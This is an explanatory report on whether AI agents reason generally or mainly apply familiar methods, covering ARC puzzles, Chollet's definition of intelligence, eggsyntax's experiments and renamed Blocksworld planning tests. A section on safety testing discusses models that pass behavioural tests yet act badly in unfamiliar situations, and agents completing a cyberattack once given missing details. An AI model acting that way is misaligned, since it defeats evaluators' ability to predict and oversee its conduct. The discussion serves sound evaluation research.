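# Do Current AI Agents Navigate Familiar Problems or Reason Generally?

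## What is the difference between navigating familiar problems and reasoning generally?

An AI agent is a large language model that acts in steps. It reads a description of its situation, chooses an action such as opening a file or clicking a button, sees the result, and chooses again. These agents now finish long software tasks and prove theorems that mathematicians had not yet proved, and researchers disagree about what makes that possible.

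One explanation for agents' success is adaptive navigation, in which an agent recognises the kind of problem it faces, applies a method its training covered, and uses feedback to correct mistakes. The rival explanation is general-purpose reasoning, in which an agent works out the rules of a problem and plans with them, whether or not it has met that kind of problem before. The two are hard to tell apart on routine work, but they predict different behaviour when little in the agent's training resembles the task.

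### Agents, harnesses and problem spaces

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out the actions it writes down. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the same model can behave very differently when its prompts, tools, memory or execution loop change. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, reports that the model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. An agent's success may therefore be partly due to the work of whoever wrote its harness.

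The idea of a problem space comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who from the late 1950s wrote computer programs to explain how people solve problems. According to the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson's *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), a problem space in their theory consists of a representation of the problem's states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a goal.

An old river puzzle illustrates states, actions and goals. Three missionaries and three cannibals stand on a bank with a boat that carries at most two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. A state is the number of each group on the near bank plus the position of the boat, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, 20 of them safe. An action is a crossing by one or two people. The goal is the state with everyone on the far side. Newell and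 Simon claimed that people reach the goal by heuristic search: they pick a crossing tentatively, imagine its outcome, judge whether it helps, and back up if it does not. People go wrong when they judge a crossing. Most count the people on the far bank, a sensible measure that Ohlsson notes is misleading in some states, because at one point the solution requires two people to row back.

Language-model agents fit the same description. *LLM-First Search* (2025) studies how such agents explore possible solutions. The agent receives a description of the task, a text description of the current state and a list of valid next actions. It picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent is given the problem space and only has to find a path through it.

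Most problems do not come with a problem space already defined. Simon and Newell themselves asked in 1971, in a line Ohlsson quotes, "How do people generate a problem space when confronted with a new task?" Ohlsson adds that prior experience cannot be the answer if the problem really is unfamiliar. The two accounts of AI agents differ on this question, since under adaptive navigation an agent takes the problem space mostly from memory, while a general reasoner has to build it.

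### The two procedures

An agent that navigates starts by matching an error message, a file layout or the wording of a request to a class of problems in its training data. The match gives the agent a method and an expectation of what each step should produce. The agent takes the first step and compares the result with that expectation. If the two differ slightly, it adjusts the method by trying another file or parameter. If the mismatch persists, it drops the method and recalls a different one. It never has to derive the rules of the domain, because they are built into the method.

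This works only where the training data represent the domain well (knowledge coverage) and errors show up in the results. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a contest in abstract puzzles, says that current AI can reliably automate tasks under nearly the same conditions, when the pretraining data contain enough knowledge of the task and the task provides feedback that someone can verify.

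A general reasoner first observes, and often acts just to see what happens. It infers rules from the changes and combines them into a world model, a description of the problem, internal or written down, that predicts what each action will do. It then searches the model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, carries out the plan, and watches for results the model did not predict. *ARC-AGI-3* divides this work into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) draws on cognitive science to argue that people adapt quickly to new conditions by building and refining such models, and proposes testing machines for the same ability.

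A world model can be an ordinary computer program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) recounts that language models have already written programs that simulate an environment and then planned with them. The paper adds that when the environment is unknown at the start, there is generally no complete way to check the program. The agent has to test it by acting. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents a system for playing games with undisclosed rules that treats every failed plan as a counterexample to the model used to make it. The paper calls this process "goal-directed falsification".

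The navigator therefore responds to an error by adjusting its method or looking for another one, while the general reasoner uses the error to find out which of its rules is false.

### A failing test and an unlabelled panel

To illustrate how to evaluate coding agents, Anthropic uses the example of a login system that lets users in when the password field is empty. Suppose a software test for this case fails and an agent has to fix the code.

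When the agent navigates, it recognises a missing input check, one of the most common faults in web software, and recalls the standard fix, which is to reject empty values before comparing passwords. It makes the edit and runs the tests. The test that had failed now passes, but another one breaks because guest accounts in this system have no password. The agent exempts guests and runs the tests again.

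An agent that reasons generally reads the login code, traces what happens to an empty value, and concludes that the comparison never runs. Using its model of the code, it predicts that an earlier check will block the login. When it adds the check, the guest test breaks, which shows that its model lacked a rule about guests. The agent adds that rule to its model, exempts guests from the check, and runs the tests again.

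The two logs of actions would contain the same entries in the same order. Both solutions would also get the same grade, because SWE-bench Verified, the usual benchmark for such work, passes a solution if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. Passing is evidence that the agent can repair software, but it doesn't show whether the agent recognized a familiar problem or reasoned its way to the fix.

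Now the same agent faces a panel with four unlabelled buttons, three lamps in a row and a locked hatch. The middle lamp is on. Nobody has told the agent what the buttons do or what its goal is. The first three buttons turn on the left, middle and right lamps respectively. The fourth changes no lamp but reverses the other three, so that they turn their lamps off. The hatch opens when the outer lamps are on and the middle one is off.

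A navigating agent tries methods it knows from similar problems. In many puzzles, each button toggles a lamp and the player has to light them all, so the agent presses buttons one and three, which leaves all three lamps on. The hatch stays shut. The agent then tries to turn all the lamps off and presses button one again, but the lamp stays on, which a toggle would not allow. It moves to another remembered method, perhaps treating the buttons as a combination lock that needs a certain order of presses, and that fits no better. It may still open the hatch by luck, because three lamps and one hidden switch have only 2⁴ = 16 possible states. With twenty lamps there would be 2²¹, or about two million, and the agent would be unlikely to open the hatch by luck.

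The general reasoner presses each button once and writes down what changes. Button one turns on the left lamp, button two leaves the middle lamp on, button three turns on the right lamp, and button four has no visible effect. When the reasoner presses button one again, the left lamp goes off. Toggling would explain this, but not why button two left the middle lamp on. If button four reverses what the other buttons do, both results make sense, and button two should now turn the middle lamp off. The reasoner presses it, and the middle lamp goes off.

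After six presses, the agent has a world model but still no stated goal, so it guesses that the hatch matters and that some pattern of lamps opens it. It has seen five of the eight possible patterns, all with the hatch shut. It searches its model for the shortest route through the other three and finds a four-press route. The hatch opens on the fourth press.

*OPINE-World* formalizes this kind of situation. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, but the agent sees only an observation $\omega_t = g(s_t)$. It takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$ and returns a reward. The agent has to discover the structure of the states, the meaning of the actions, the rule $T$, the reward function and the goal. On the panel, $g$ shows the lamps and hides the switch, and $T$ is the rule about the buttons. In the login task, nearly all of this is visible to the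 agent, because the commands have documentation, the agent can read the code, and the tests define success.

### Two ends of a scale

An agent that navigates familiar problems does much more than a lookup table. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) described a table that matches each new input to the nearest stored one and returns the stored response. With unlimited training data, he argued, such a table could "solve" any video game, but adding data would never improve its ability to generalise. A navigating agent combines methods, fits them to code it has never seen, and notices when a result is off. Over hundreds of steps, those corrections can take it to a result that appears nowhere in its training data. Chollet and colleagues stress how far AI reasoning depends on knowledge, but they still credit current systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence" and some ability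 to adapt to tasks a little outside what they know.

Even a general reasoner starts with some built-in knowledge or assumptions. Learning from data, for example, requires assumptions about the data. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver relied on a table of actions. At each step, the program found a difference between the current state and the goal, then looked up an action that would reduce that difference. The method was general, but Ohlsson points out that the programmers had to write a new table for every type of task.

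Methods also vary in how broadly they apply. Ohlsson compares the instruction to press the red button at the left front corner of one make of projector with the advice to find the power button on any electrical device. The instruction leaves nothing to work out but is useless elsewhere, while the advice applies almost everywhere but leaves the user to find the button. A sceptic could say that "press each button once and note what changes" is just a very broad method, which any model would have picked up from the many descriptions of experiments in its training data. The sceptic could then conclude that a general reasoner is a navigator with broad methods.

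This is partly right, and it is the main reason to treat the two accounts as ends of a scale. But they still differ in where the agent gets the rules of the particular problem. However much an agent has read about experiments, it can only learn from the panel that button four reverses the other three.

One system may also do both. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) drew an older version of this contrast between pattern recognition, which prioritizes prediction, and model-building, which prioritizes explanation. It described model-building as the core of human thought, but argued that pattern recognition can support it by letting the necessary inferences take less computation. An agent at the panel might work out the rules from scratch and then run a textbook search algorithm from memory. In the login task, it might try the standard remedy first and trace the code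 only if that fails.

### What can be unfamiliar about a problem

A problem can be new in its surface, its structure or its goal, and the two accounts make different predictions for each.

A problem's surface is its names and format. If every function and variable name in the login code is replaced with a random string, the program runs as before. An agent that recognised the fault by the word "password" can no longer use that cue, while one that traces values through the code can still trace them, though more slowly.

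The structure is the set of rules, and a familiar surface can mislead an agent about it. Suppose the panel's buttons were labeled "lamp 1", "lamp 2", "lamp 3" and "spare". An agent relying on recognition would be inclined to ignore "spare", the one button that matters, and would choose the wrong method with no warning.

People also find it hard when only the goal changes. They are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a plane. But when asked for the longest route through the same points, Chollet reports, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point. The goal can also be missing, as it was on the panel.

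A poor score on a "novel" task is hard to interpret without knowing what was new about it. If an agent fails when only the names have changed, that is strong evidence against general reasoning, because the underlying problem is the same. Failure after a change of rules is weaker evidence, because the new rules may be harder for any solver.

### Chollet's levels of generalisation

Chollet also proposed a scale for how far a system can go beyond what it has met before. He distinguished four degrees.

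| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty in them | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after dense training on similar cases | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A household robot that can make coffee in a strange kitchen |
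| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

In 2019 he thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation. Agents that repair software they have never seen now arguably achieve it, at least within programming. If these agents are navigating adaptively, that would explain local generalisation and much of broad generalisation. Saying that they reason generally means claiming that they are capable of extreme generalisation.

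Chollet also distinguishes what is new to a system from what is new to its developer. A system may handle a situation it has never met because its developer had met it and built in the answer. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalisation, which counts only situations new to both the system and its developer. An agent that beats a game with a harness written for that game has not shown this kind of generalisation.

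The scale leads to his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks lay from that experience. If two systems have the same prior knowledge and the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. In his formal version, an intelligent system produces a "skill program", which then responds to new situations on its own. A chess engine is a skill program, and the intelligence that produced it belonged to its programmers. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

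*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one either. The definition is useful in the dispute about agents mainly because it gives experimenters something to count. Both agents might open the hatch, but the number of presses each one needed would still be informative. The definition also rules out a plain yes or no to whether agents reason generally, because Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks.

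## Why think that current agents mainly navigate familiar domains?

The case for adaptive navigation starts from where AI succeeds and where it disappoints. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, made this case bluntly on a podcast in March 2026, saying that language models only pretend to be intelligent. He thought this was fine for a great many tasks, "until you get to the point where it can't pretend anymore". *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his remarks.

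Chollet and colleagues make the argument most fully, in their January 2026 report on the ARC Prize contest, and they don't call anything a pretence. With additions from other writers, it has six premises:

1. AI automates tasks reliably when its training data cover the domain and someone can check the result, and it does much worse elsewhere.
2. High scores on puzzles designed to be new don't count against this, because the puzzles had become familiar.
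3. Programming, where agents do best, is unusually well documented and easy to check.
4. Models improve one domain at a time, as developers supply data and practice.
5. Agents are bad at finding out things that nobody wrote down.
6. Human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way.

If all six premises are true, the best explanation of agents' record is that they mostly navigate familiar domains. Some of the premises are much better supported than others.

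### Coverage and checkable results

Chollet and colleagues describe current systems as using a "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it, uses the result to propose a better one, and repeats. The loop depends on training data because the model must know the domain to propose solutions worth checking. The check then picks out the good ones. ARC puzzles suit this loop because each comes with worked examples, so any proposed rule that fails to reproduce them is wrong. Poetiq, a developer, built a harness that runs such a loop. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

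The ARC team argues that reasoning depends on knowledge, citing AI's successes in 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, at the International Mathematical Olympiad and at the ICPC, a university programming contest. These fields all have plenty of training data and clear right answers. But successes in well-covered fields can't show that AI fails in poorly covered ones without a comparison between the two.

In a July 2026 talk hosted by OpenAI, Gabriel Manso of MIT presented a test that turns recent scientific papers into questions a model has not seen before. Across 260 papers in seven fields, GPT-5.5 did much better in some fields than in others, and better in quantum physics than in general relativity. Uneven knowledge in the model would explain these differences, but so would harder questions in some fields.

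*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that by August AI had sped up the discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities much more than the search for better algorithms, where the public record showed no appreciable acceleration. This search, called algorithmic optimisation, ought to be an easy case, since published code is plentiful and a computer can score each attempt. In January, researchers had reported that a simple model advanced the state of the art on all five optimisation problems they tried. So plentiful published examples and automatic scoring do not seem to be enough to predict where AI will speed up discovery.

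It is also unclear what counts as covered by the training data. One programmer, commenting on *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, pointed out that models can combine features that never appeared together in a training example. If every recombination of existing texts counts as familiar, it is hard to say what would be unfamiliar. People can always decide after a failure that the task must have been unfamiliar, but this "explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance". Another commenter added that any realistic task resembles the training data in some respects and differs from it in others, so nobody can cleanly separate failures on familiar tasks from failures on unfamiliar ones.

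I think this is the strongest objection to the coverage premise as people usually state it. To test the premise, someone would have to measure, before an agent attempts a task, how well the training data cover it, or change a familiar task in a known way and predict how much the agent's performance will drop.

### How a secret test can become familiar

The ARC puzzles were meant to avoid this problem by making every task new. A puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the official test puzzles secret, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

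Chollet and colleagues argue that developers can "overfit" such a test anyway, so that a model's score overstates how well it handles new problems in general. Suppose one public puzzle requires mirroring the whole grid, and another requires recolouring the largest shape. A secret puzzle then requires mirroring only the largest shape. A model that trained on many public puzzles has never seen this one, but it has learned that grids contain shapes, that size and symmetry often matter, and that rules tend to be short, so it has few combinations left to try. Secrecy protects the answers, but a model that can adapt a little can still find them because it already knows what kind of problem to expect.

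Contestants deliberately create this kind of familiarity. The team that won the 2025 contest, scoring 24% on the secret puzzles, relied heavily on synthetic training data.

The ARC team also found signs that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC material in its training data. Their software gave the model each grid as rows of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning included the lines "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but nothing about a row of digits suggests those colours. The model had evidently learned the colour code in training and recognised the format from the digits alone.

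This is good evidence of contamination in the broad sense, where the training data includes material very similar to the test. It is much weaker evidence about how Gemini 3 solved the puzzles, because knowing that 3 means green does not reveal a puzzle's rule, and a person who had practised on the public puzzles would probably think in colours too. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the familiarity helped or tell whether anyone intended it.

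Their own report also gives a reason not to attribute too much of the score to familiarity. CompressARC, a tiny network with 76,000 adjustable numbers, starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. It isn't a language model, so its results are weak evidence about how language models work, but they show that a machine can solve some of these puzzles without earlier training.

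Scores on other benchmarks are hard to interpret too. The review *AI in 2025* argues that most benchmarks are weak evidence even of which of two models is more capable. On the three measures its author distrusts least, progress in 2025 was as fast as it had been over the whole earlier language-model era, but the author does not find those numbers convincing on their own.

### Programming as a special case

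Haldar argues in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that programming is a misleading example of general-purpose reasoning. People who believe in such reasoning often point to coding agents because they plan and carry out long pieces of work on software they have never seen. But the internet is full of code and of writing about how programmers test, debug, review each other's changes and analyse failures. An agent can learn from this that it should run the tests after an edit. Coding agents also get feedback within seconds. And the people who build the models are programmers, so they notice weaknesses in coding and have a strong reason to fix them.

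Few other jobs have all of these advantages. A marketing campaign may take months to show results, and the quality of legal advice may only become clear years later. Haldar says that in many specialised fields, experts carry most of what they know in their heads and often can't put it into words.

This is a good reason not to assume that agents will do as well in, say, drug discovery as in programming, but it is only weak evidence that coding agents work by recall. Plentiful data and fast feedback also help agents learn to reason, and Haldar himself describes coding agents as improvising a plan for each new problem. Whether their work on software and proofs goes beyond known methods is a separate question that depends on what they produced.

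### One domain at a time

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* (December 2025), Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a related argument about the work needed to give a model a new ability. If a leading developer wants its model to handle a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers may have to find or generate large amounts of data, remove duplicates and poor text, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng says a typical person has read and practised far less but can generalise to a much wider range of tasks.

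If models reasoned generally, it is hard to see why developers would need to do all this work. One commenter on *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* described an army of developers who look for things models can't yet do and train them to do those things. This work also makes a model's later success harder to interpret. An agent that fails at a task in spring and succeeds in autumn may have become a better reasoner, or its developer may have trained it on that kind of task. Chollet's concept of developer-aware generalisation is meant to distinguish these cases.

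Still, we can't tell how a trained model works from the amount of training it needed alone. Practice in many narrow environments could produce skills that carry over to new ones, and we need experiments to find out how often this happens.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress*, offers economic evidence for the same view. He writes that AI has overcome one supposed barrier after another, including general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. In 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of all knowledge work, but it had not done so when he wrote. He concludes that people were right to raise their standards for general intelligence. But jobs require more than reasoning, and a model that forgets everything between conversations could do a job poorly for that reason alone.

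Ng expects piecemeal improvement to keep driving rapid progress, helped by models' ability to generalise, though limited. Chollet and colleagues similarly expect the set of automated domains to grow as the cost of collecting knowledge and building checks falls. Agents with limited generality could still be very useful. If an agent can do 95 of every 100 tasks in a job, a person only has to do the other five, provided that someone can tell which five they are.

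### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The programmer who objected to the idea of familiarity attributed most of the failures they saw to the model not having enough information about the situation. In the same LessWrong discussion, they said Claude came close to or exceeded their own competence once it knew everything relevant about a research problem, including which approaches had failed and why. Giving Claude this information took long and careful explanations.

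Agents are supposed to collect this information themselves, but the programmer found that they do it badly. According to the programmer, Claude is unreliable until it has enough context, but it has to start gathering context without any, and mistakes at this stage spoil everything that follows. The programmer therefore preferred to lead the model through a fixed sequence of stages.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) proposes a general account of language models that fits this experience. It holds that a model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and that the text it is given steers the extrapolation. The paper treats this as the default explanation unless contrary evidence emerges. If this account is right, a detailed briefing improves results by pointing the model at the right patterns.

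A clever new employee would also do badly without a briefing, so an agent that fails for lack of information may still be able to reason generally. How it behaves when it could find the information itself is better evidence. In the earlier example of the unlabelled panel, the general reasoner began by pressing each button to see what it did. An agent that skips this stage, or does it carelessly, lacks the ability that most clearly separates a general reasoner from a navigator. The programmer's account is direct evidence about this ability, but it is one person's experience with the models of early 2026.

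### Are people any different?

Chollet and colleagues write that AI reasoning is bound to knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not. Their main evidence is that people with no special training can solve ARC puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people solved.

A puzzle could meet that bar even if eight out of ten people fail it. The puzzles also rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire before about the age of four, such as the idea that the world contains separate objects. So people solve the puzzles using knowledge that nearly everyone has, and the claim has to be that they get much further with it than current agents do.

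Several participants in the forum debate doubt that people get much further. One of them, in the discussion of Howard's podcast, imagined a hard problem whose solution needs five ideas. While only three of the ideas exist, almost nobody can solve it, because solving it would require seeing which three matter and inventing the other two. Once all five are known, several groups find the solution at about the same time. On this view, most human discovery combines known ideas, with an occasional small new step.

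*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024) gives the example of seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which is easy to define but very hard for people to play in their heads. A commenter on the post recalled that the chess champion Viswanathan Anand, after winning perhaps his most creative game, said the position was the same as in a game from a century earlier. The commenter suggested that pattern matching and original thinking may be the same thing.

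Another commenter on the podcast gave the best answer to this, pointing out that humans started with no written knowledge or training data and invented language, mathematics and science. That took billions of people and thousands of years, so it is poor evidence about what one person can do in an afternoon, but it does show that human reasoning creates new knowledge over time. The gap between agents and an ordinary individual at work looks much smaller than the ARC report suggests.

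### A writer who changed his mind

Eggsyntax defined general reasoning much as this report does, as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in novel situations. In June 2024 he considered three kinds of failure the strongest evidence against general reasoning in language models. The models did badly at rearranging blocks, and failed almost completely when researchers disguised the words in the problem. They also did badly at scheduling meetings and trips, and at ARC puzzles. He said he didn't know whether language models could reason generally, and he gave a 65% chance that the current approach, with added tools, would lead to AI that does original AI research.

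The post also covered a less pessimistic explanation from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who blamed unreliability. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its probability of completing a 15-step task is $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.86. An unreliable agent could therefore seem unable to plan when it only needs to make fewer mistakes.

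A commenter soon found that the scheduling benchmark was full of errors, including a meeting problem that depended on a travel time the text never gave. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which solved about half of the disguised block problems. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (November 2024), eggsyntax called this improvement significant evidence for general reasoning and raised his estimate from 65% to 80%. He acknowledged that the comparison with older models wasn't entirely fair, because o1-preview used much more computation per problem.

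He and his collaborators then ran their own test, described in *Numberwang* in January 2025. They told a model that a hidden rule governed certain lists of whole numbers and gave it three lists that obeyed the rule. In each of up to 19 rounds, the model could propose five more lists and learn which ones fitted. Eleven models tried ten rules each and found 11% of them on average. Claude 3.6 Sonnet did best, finding four, while o1-preview found three and four models found none.

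How the models failed matters more than their scores, which are almost two years old. Apart from basic formatting errors, the main problem was that they rarely tried to disprove their own hypotheses, despite instructions to do so. When a list contradicted its hypothesis, a model sometimes added a special case instead of dropping the hypothesis. We would expect an agent that navigates familiar domains to do the same with a method that almost works. One rule was also easier for the models than the researchers expected. It was a variant of a well-known number sequence, and the researchers suspected that descriptions of the sequence in the training data had helped.

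*Numberwang* argues that much existing research fails to separate reasoning from the use of training data, and its successor was meant to separate them better. A computer would generate small imaginary worlds with random names and laws, and the model would have to design experiments to find the laws. In one world, for instance, an object called a "zorple" might have a property called "zibblosity" that doubles whenever someone "splorficates" the zorple. On the series' index page, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax reports that models could do this kind of research in toy worlds, though unreliably. As of June 2026, eggsyntax's list of posts still did not include the full results.

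By then he considered the question answered. If progress continued as expected, he was 85% confident that language models would contribute meaningfully to AI research, and 80% confident that they would come to do the large majority of mental tasks as well as most people. He reasoned partly that models usually become reliable at things they can already do unreliably, as measurements by the evaluation group METR suggest. That is a reasonable expectation for software, which makes up much of what METR measures. Applying it to unfamiliar domains assumes that progress there follows the same trend, which the sceptics dispute.

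His conclusion is also narrow. He found no built-in limit that would stop language models from reasoning generally, which could be true even if Chollet and colleagues are right about how the systems of 2025 worked.

### What forecasts depend on

In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax took up the question because the answer affects forecasts of AI progress. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued from steady trends that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Eggsyntax warned that such trends can mislead if models only extend what their training covers. In that case, dangerous AI is at least one significant breakthrough away, since it is hard to imagine an AI carrying out a coup if it can't schedule a meeting.

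Commenters on his post questioned how much delay this would mean. Jan Kulveit thought a missing ingredient would mostly make forecasts more uncertain, since a small system that had it might overtake the large ones and arrive sooner. Nathan Helm-Burger expected language models to help find a better design than their own. They would only need to be good at AI research to do this, and much of that research consists of well-documented programming and experiments that produce a score.

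Many forecasts of fast progress rely on language models speeding up AI research. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax cites Aschenbrenner's forecast and the scenario *AI 2027* as examples, and argues that the speed-up depends substantially on whether models can reason generally in novel domains. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, AI laboratories had announced many efficiencies found with their own AI tools by August 2026, but the public record of algorithmic optimisation as a whole had not yet sped up.

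Skilled navigators might also produce some of that speed-up in the well-documented parts of the work. The two accounts differ more clearly on the next step, from AI research to most other mental work, where agents would need either general reasoning or a very fast way to cover every other domain. In June 2026, the British research agency ARIA (2026) still described a foundational debate over whether models can infer new rules or can only derive simple consequences of what they have seen.

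### What safety tests can predict

Some methods for keeping AI safe need the same abilities that make it dangerous. Wei Dai, commenting on eggsyntax's post, pointed to proposals in which an AI breaks a hard question into parts so that people can supervise the answer. A model that can't plan well would struggle to do this. Eggsyntax found this partly reassuring, because the methods would start to work at about the time people needed them. Wei Dai replied that developers might switch to another kind of AI, or that splitting up tasks might make a model more capable without keeping it safe.

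Tests of behaviour have the same weakness as the ARC puzzles. A developer might give a model a chance to cheat, or ask it for help with a crime, and use its good conduct to predict how it will act once deployed. If the model is mainly a navigator, that conduct may consist of learned responses to familiar situations. Keeping the test scenarios secret helps little if they closely resemble the ones used in training. The model could pass every test and still act badly in a situation unlike those it was tested on.

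When an agent that mainly navigates familiar domains fails at a dangerous task, the failure is not very reassuring either. An agent might fail to complete a cyberattack because one step depends on undocumented details of the target. It may succeed once a user supplies those details, as the programmer did for Claude's research problems, or a developer trains it on similar cases. Testers who want to rule out a dangerous ability would therefore have to give the agent the missing information first.

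If an agent reasons generally, its good conduct might carry over better to new situations, provided it has learned principles that it can apply there. But it might also find harmful actions that the testers never thought of. In both cases, testers would learn most from scenarios far from anything in the training data. They need to know what the data contain to choose such scenarios, but eggsyntax noted in 2024 that the leading companies had shown no interest in releasing comprehensive information about their training data.

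## Do agents still plan when familiar names are removed?

Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on, but they can test it on a disguised version of a problem that models certainly know. In a method called obfuscation, researchers replace every meaningful name in the problem with a random string, as in the earlier login example, and see whether the model can still solve it.

Most of these experiments use classical planning problems, in which a solver gets a complete description of the problem and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Because the description includes all the rules, the experiments show how well a model plans with rules it has been given. They don't test whether it could discover those rules itself.

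### A three-block problem under two sets of names

Researchers write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), using two files for each problem. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

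The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. Suppose block c sits on block a, with block b beside them, and the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. In PDDL, the "stack" action and the task look like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
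  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))

(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear c) (clear b) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack c from a, put c down, pick up b, stack b on c, pick up a, and stack a on b. A solver that puts a on b first has to take a off again before moving b onto c.

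Here is the same problem with random names:

```
(:action vepto
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (grusk ?x) (olim ?y))
  :effect (and (tarn ?x ?y) (olim ?x) (wexi)
               (not (grusk ?x)) (not (olim ?y))))

(:objects j4 q9 m2)
(:init (tarn m2 j4) (fodd j4) (fodd q9)
       (olim m2) (olim q9) (wexi))
(:goal (and (tarn j4 q9) (tarn q9 m2)))
```

The same six actions still solve the renamed problem. A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so both versions are equally easy for it. Even people who reason well would find the renamed version much harder to follow, because they would have to keep track of what "olim" and "grusk" do. So an agent that reasons generally might succeed slightly less often after renaming, but its success rate would not collapse.

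### The collapse on Mystery Blocksworld

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested early language models on Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with the familiar names changed. The models did poorly on ordinary Blocksworld and solved almost none of the renamed problems. Many researchers concluded that the models had been retrieving approximate solutions from their training data. Eggsyntax's doubts in 2024 were based partly on these failures.

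More recently, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, writing that current planning agents seem to be "adaptive navigators of familiar problem spaces rather than general-purpose planners". They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 102 Blocksworld tasks with their ordinary names. When the model wrote out whole plans, with as many attempts as it could make in three minutes, it solved 64%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved 85%.

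The researchers suspected that Haiku was remembering good solutions, because its plans were short even though it had no procedure for improving them. On most groups of tasks that every method solved, Haiku's plans were shorter than those from a version of Fast Downward that keeps shortening its plan until time runs out. In one group of harder tasks, Haiku's plans averaged 78 steps and the planner's averaged 93.

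But short plans are weak evidence of recall. Blocksworld has simple rules of thumb that avoid most wasted moves, and a model could apply one to an arrangement it had never seen. Göbel and colleagues acknowledge that they would need experiments with more and less familiar domains to confirm their explanation.

### Eight domains under random names

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests stronger models in an experiment of this kind, using eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. Besides Blocksworld, these include Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes to marked squares; Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors; and Childsnack, where a kitchen makes sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies.

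The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that models had seen them before. Many were far larger than the early tests. PlanBench, the usual benchmark for language models, used at most five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

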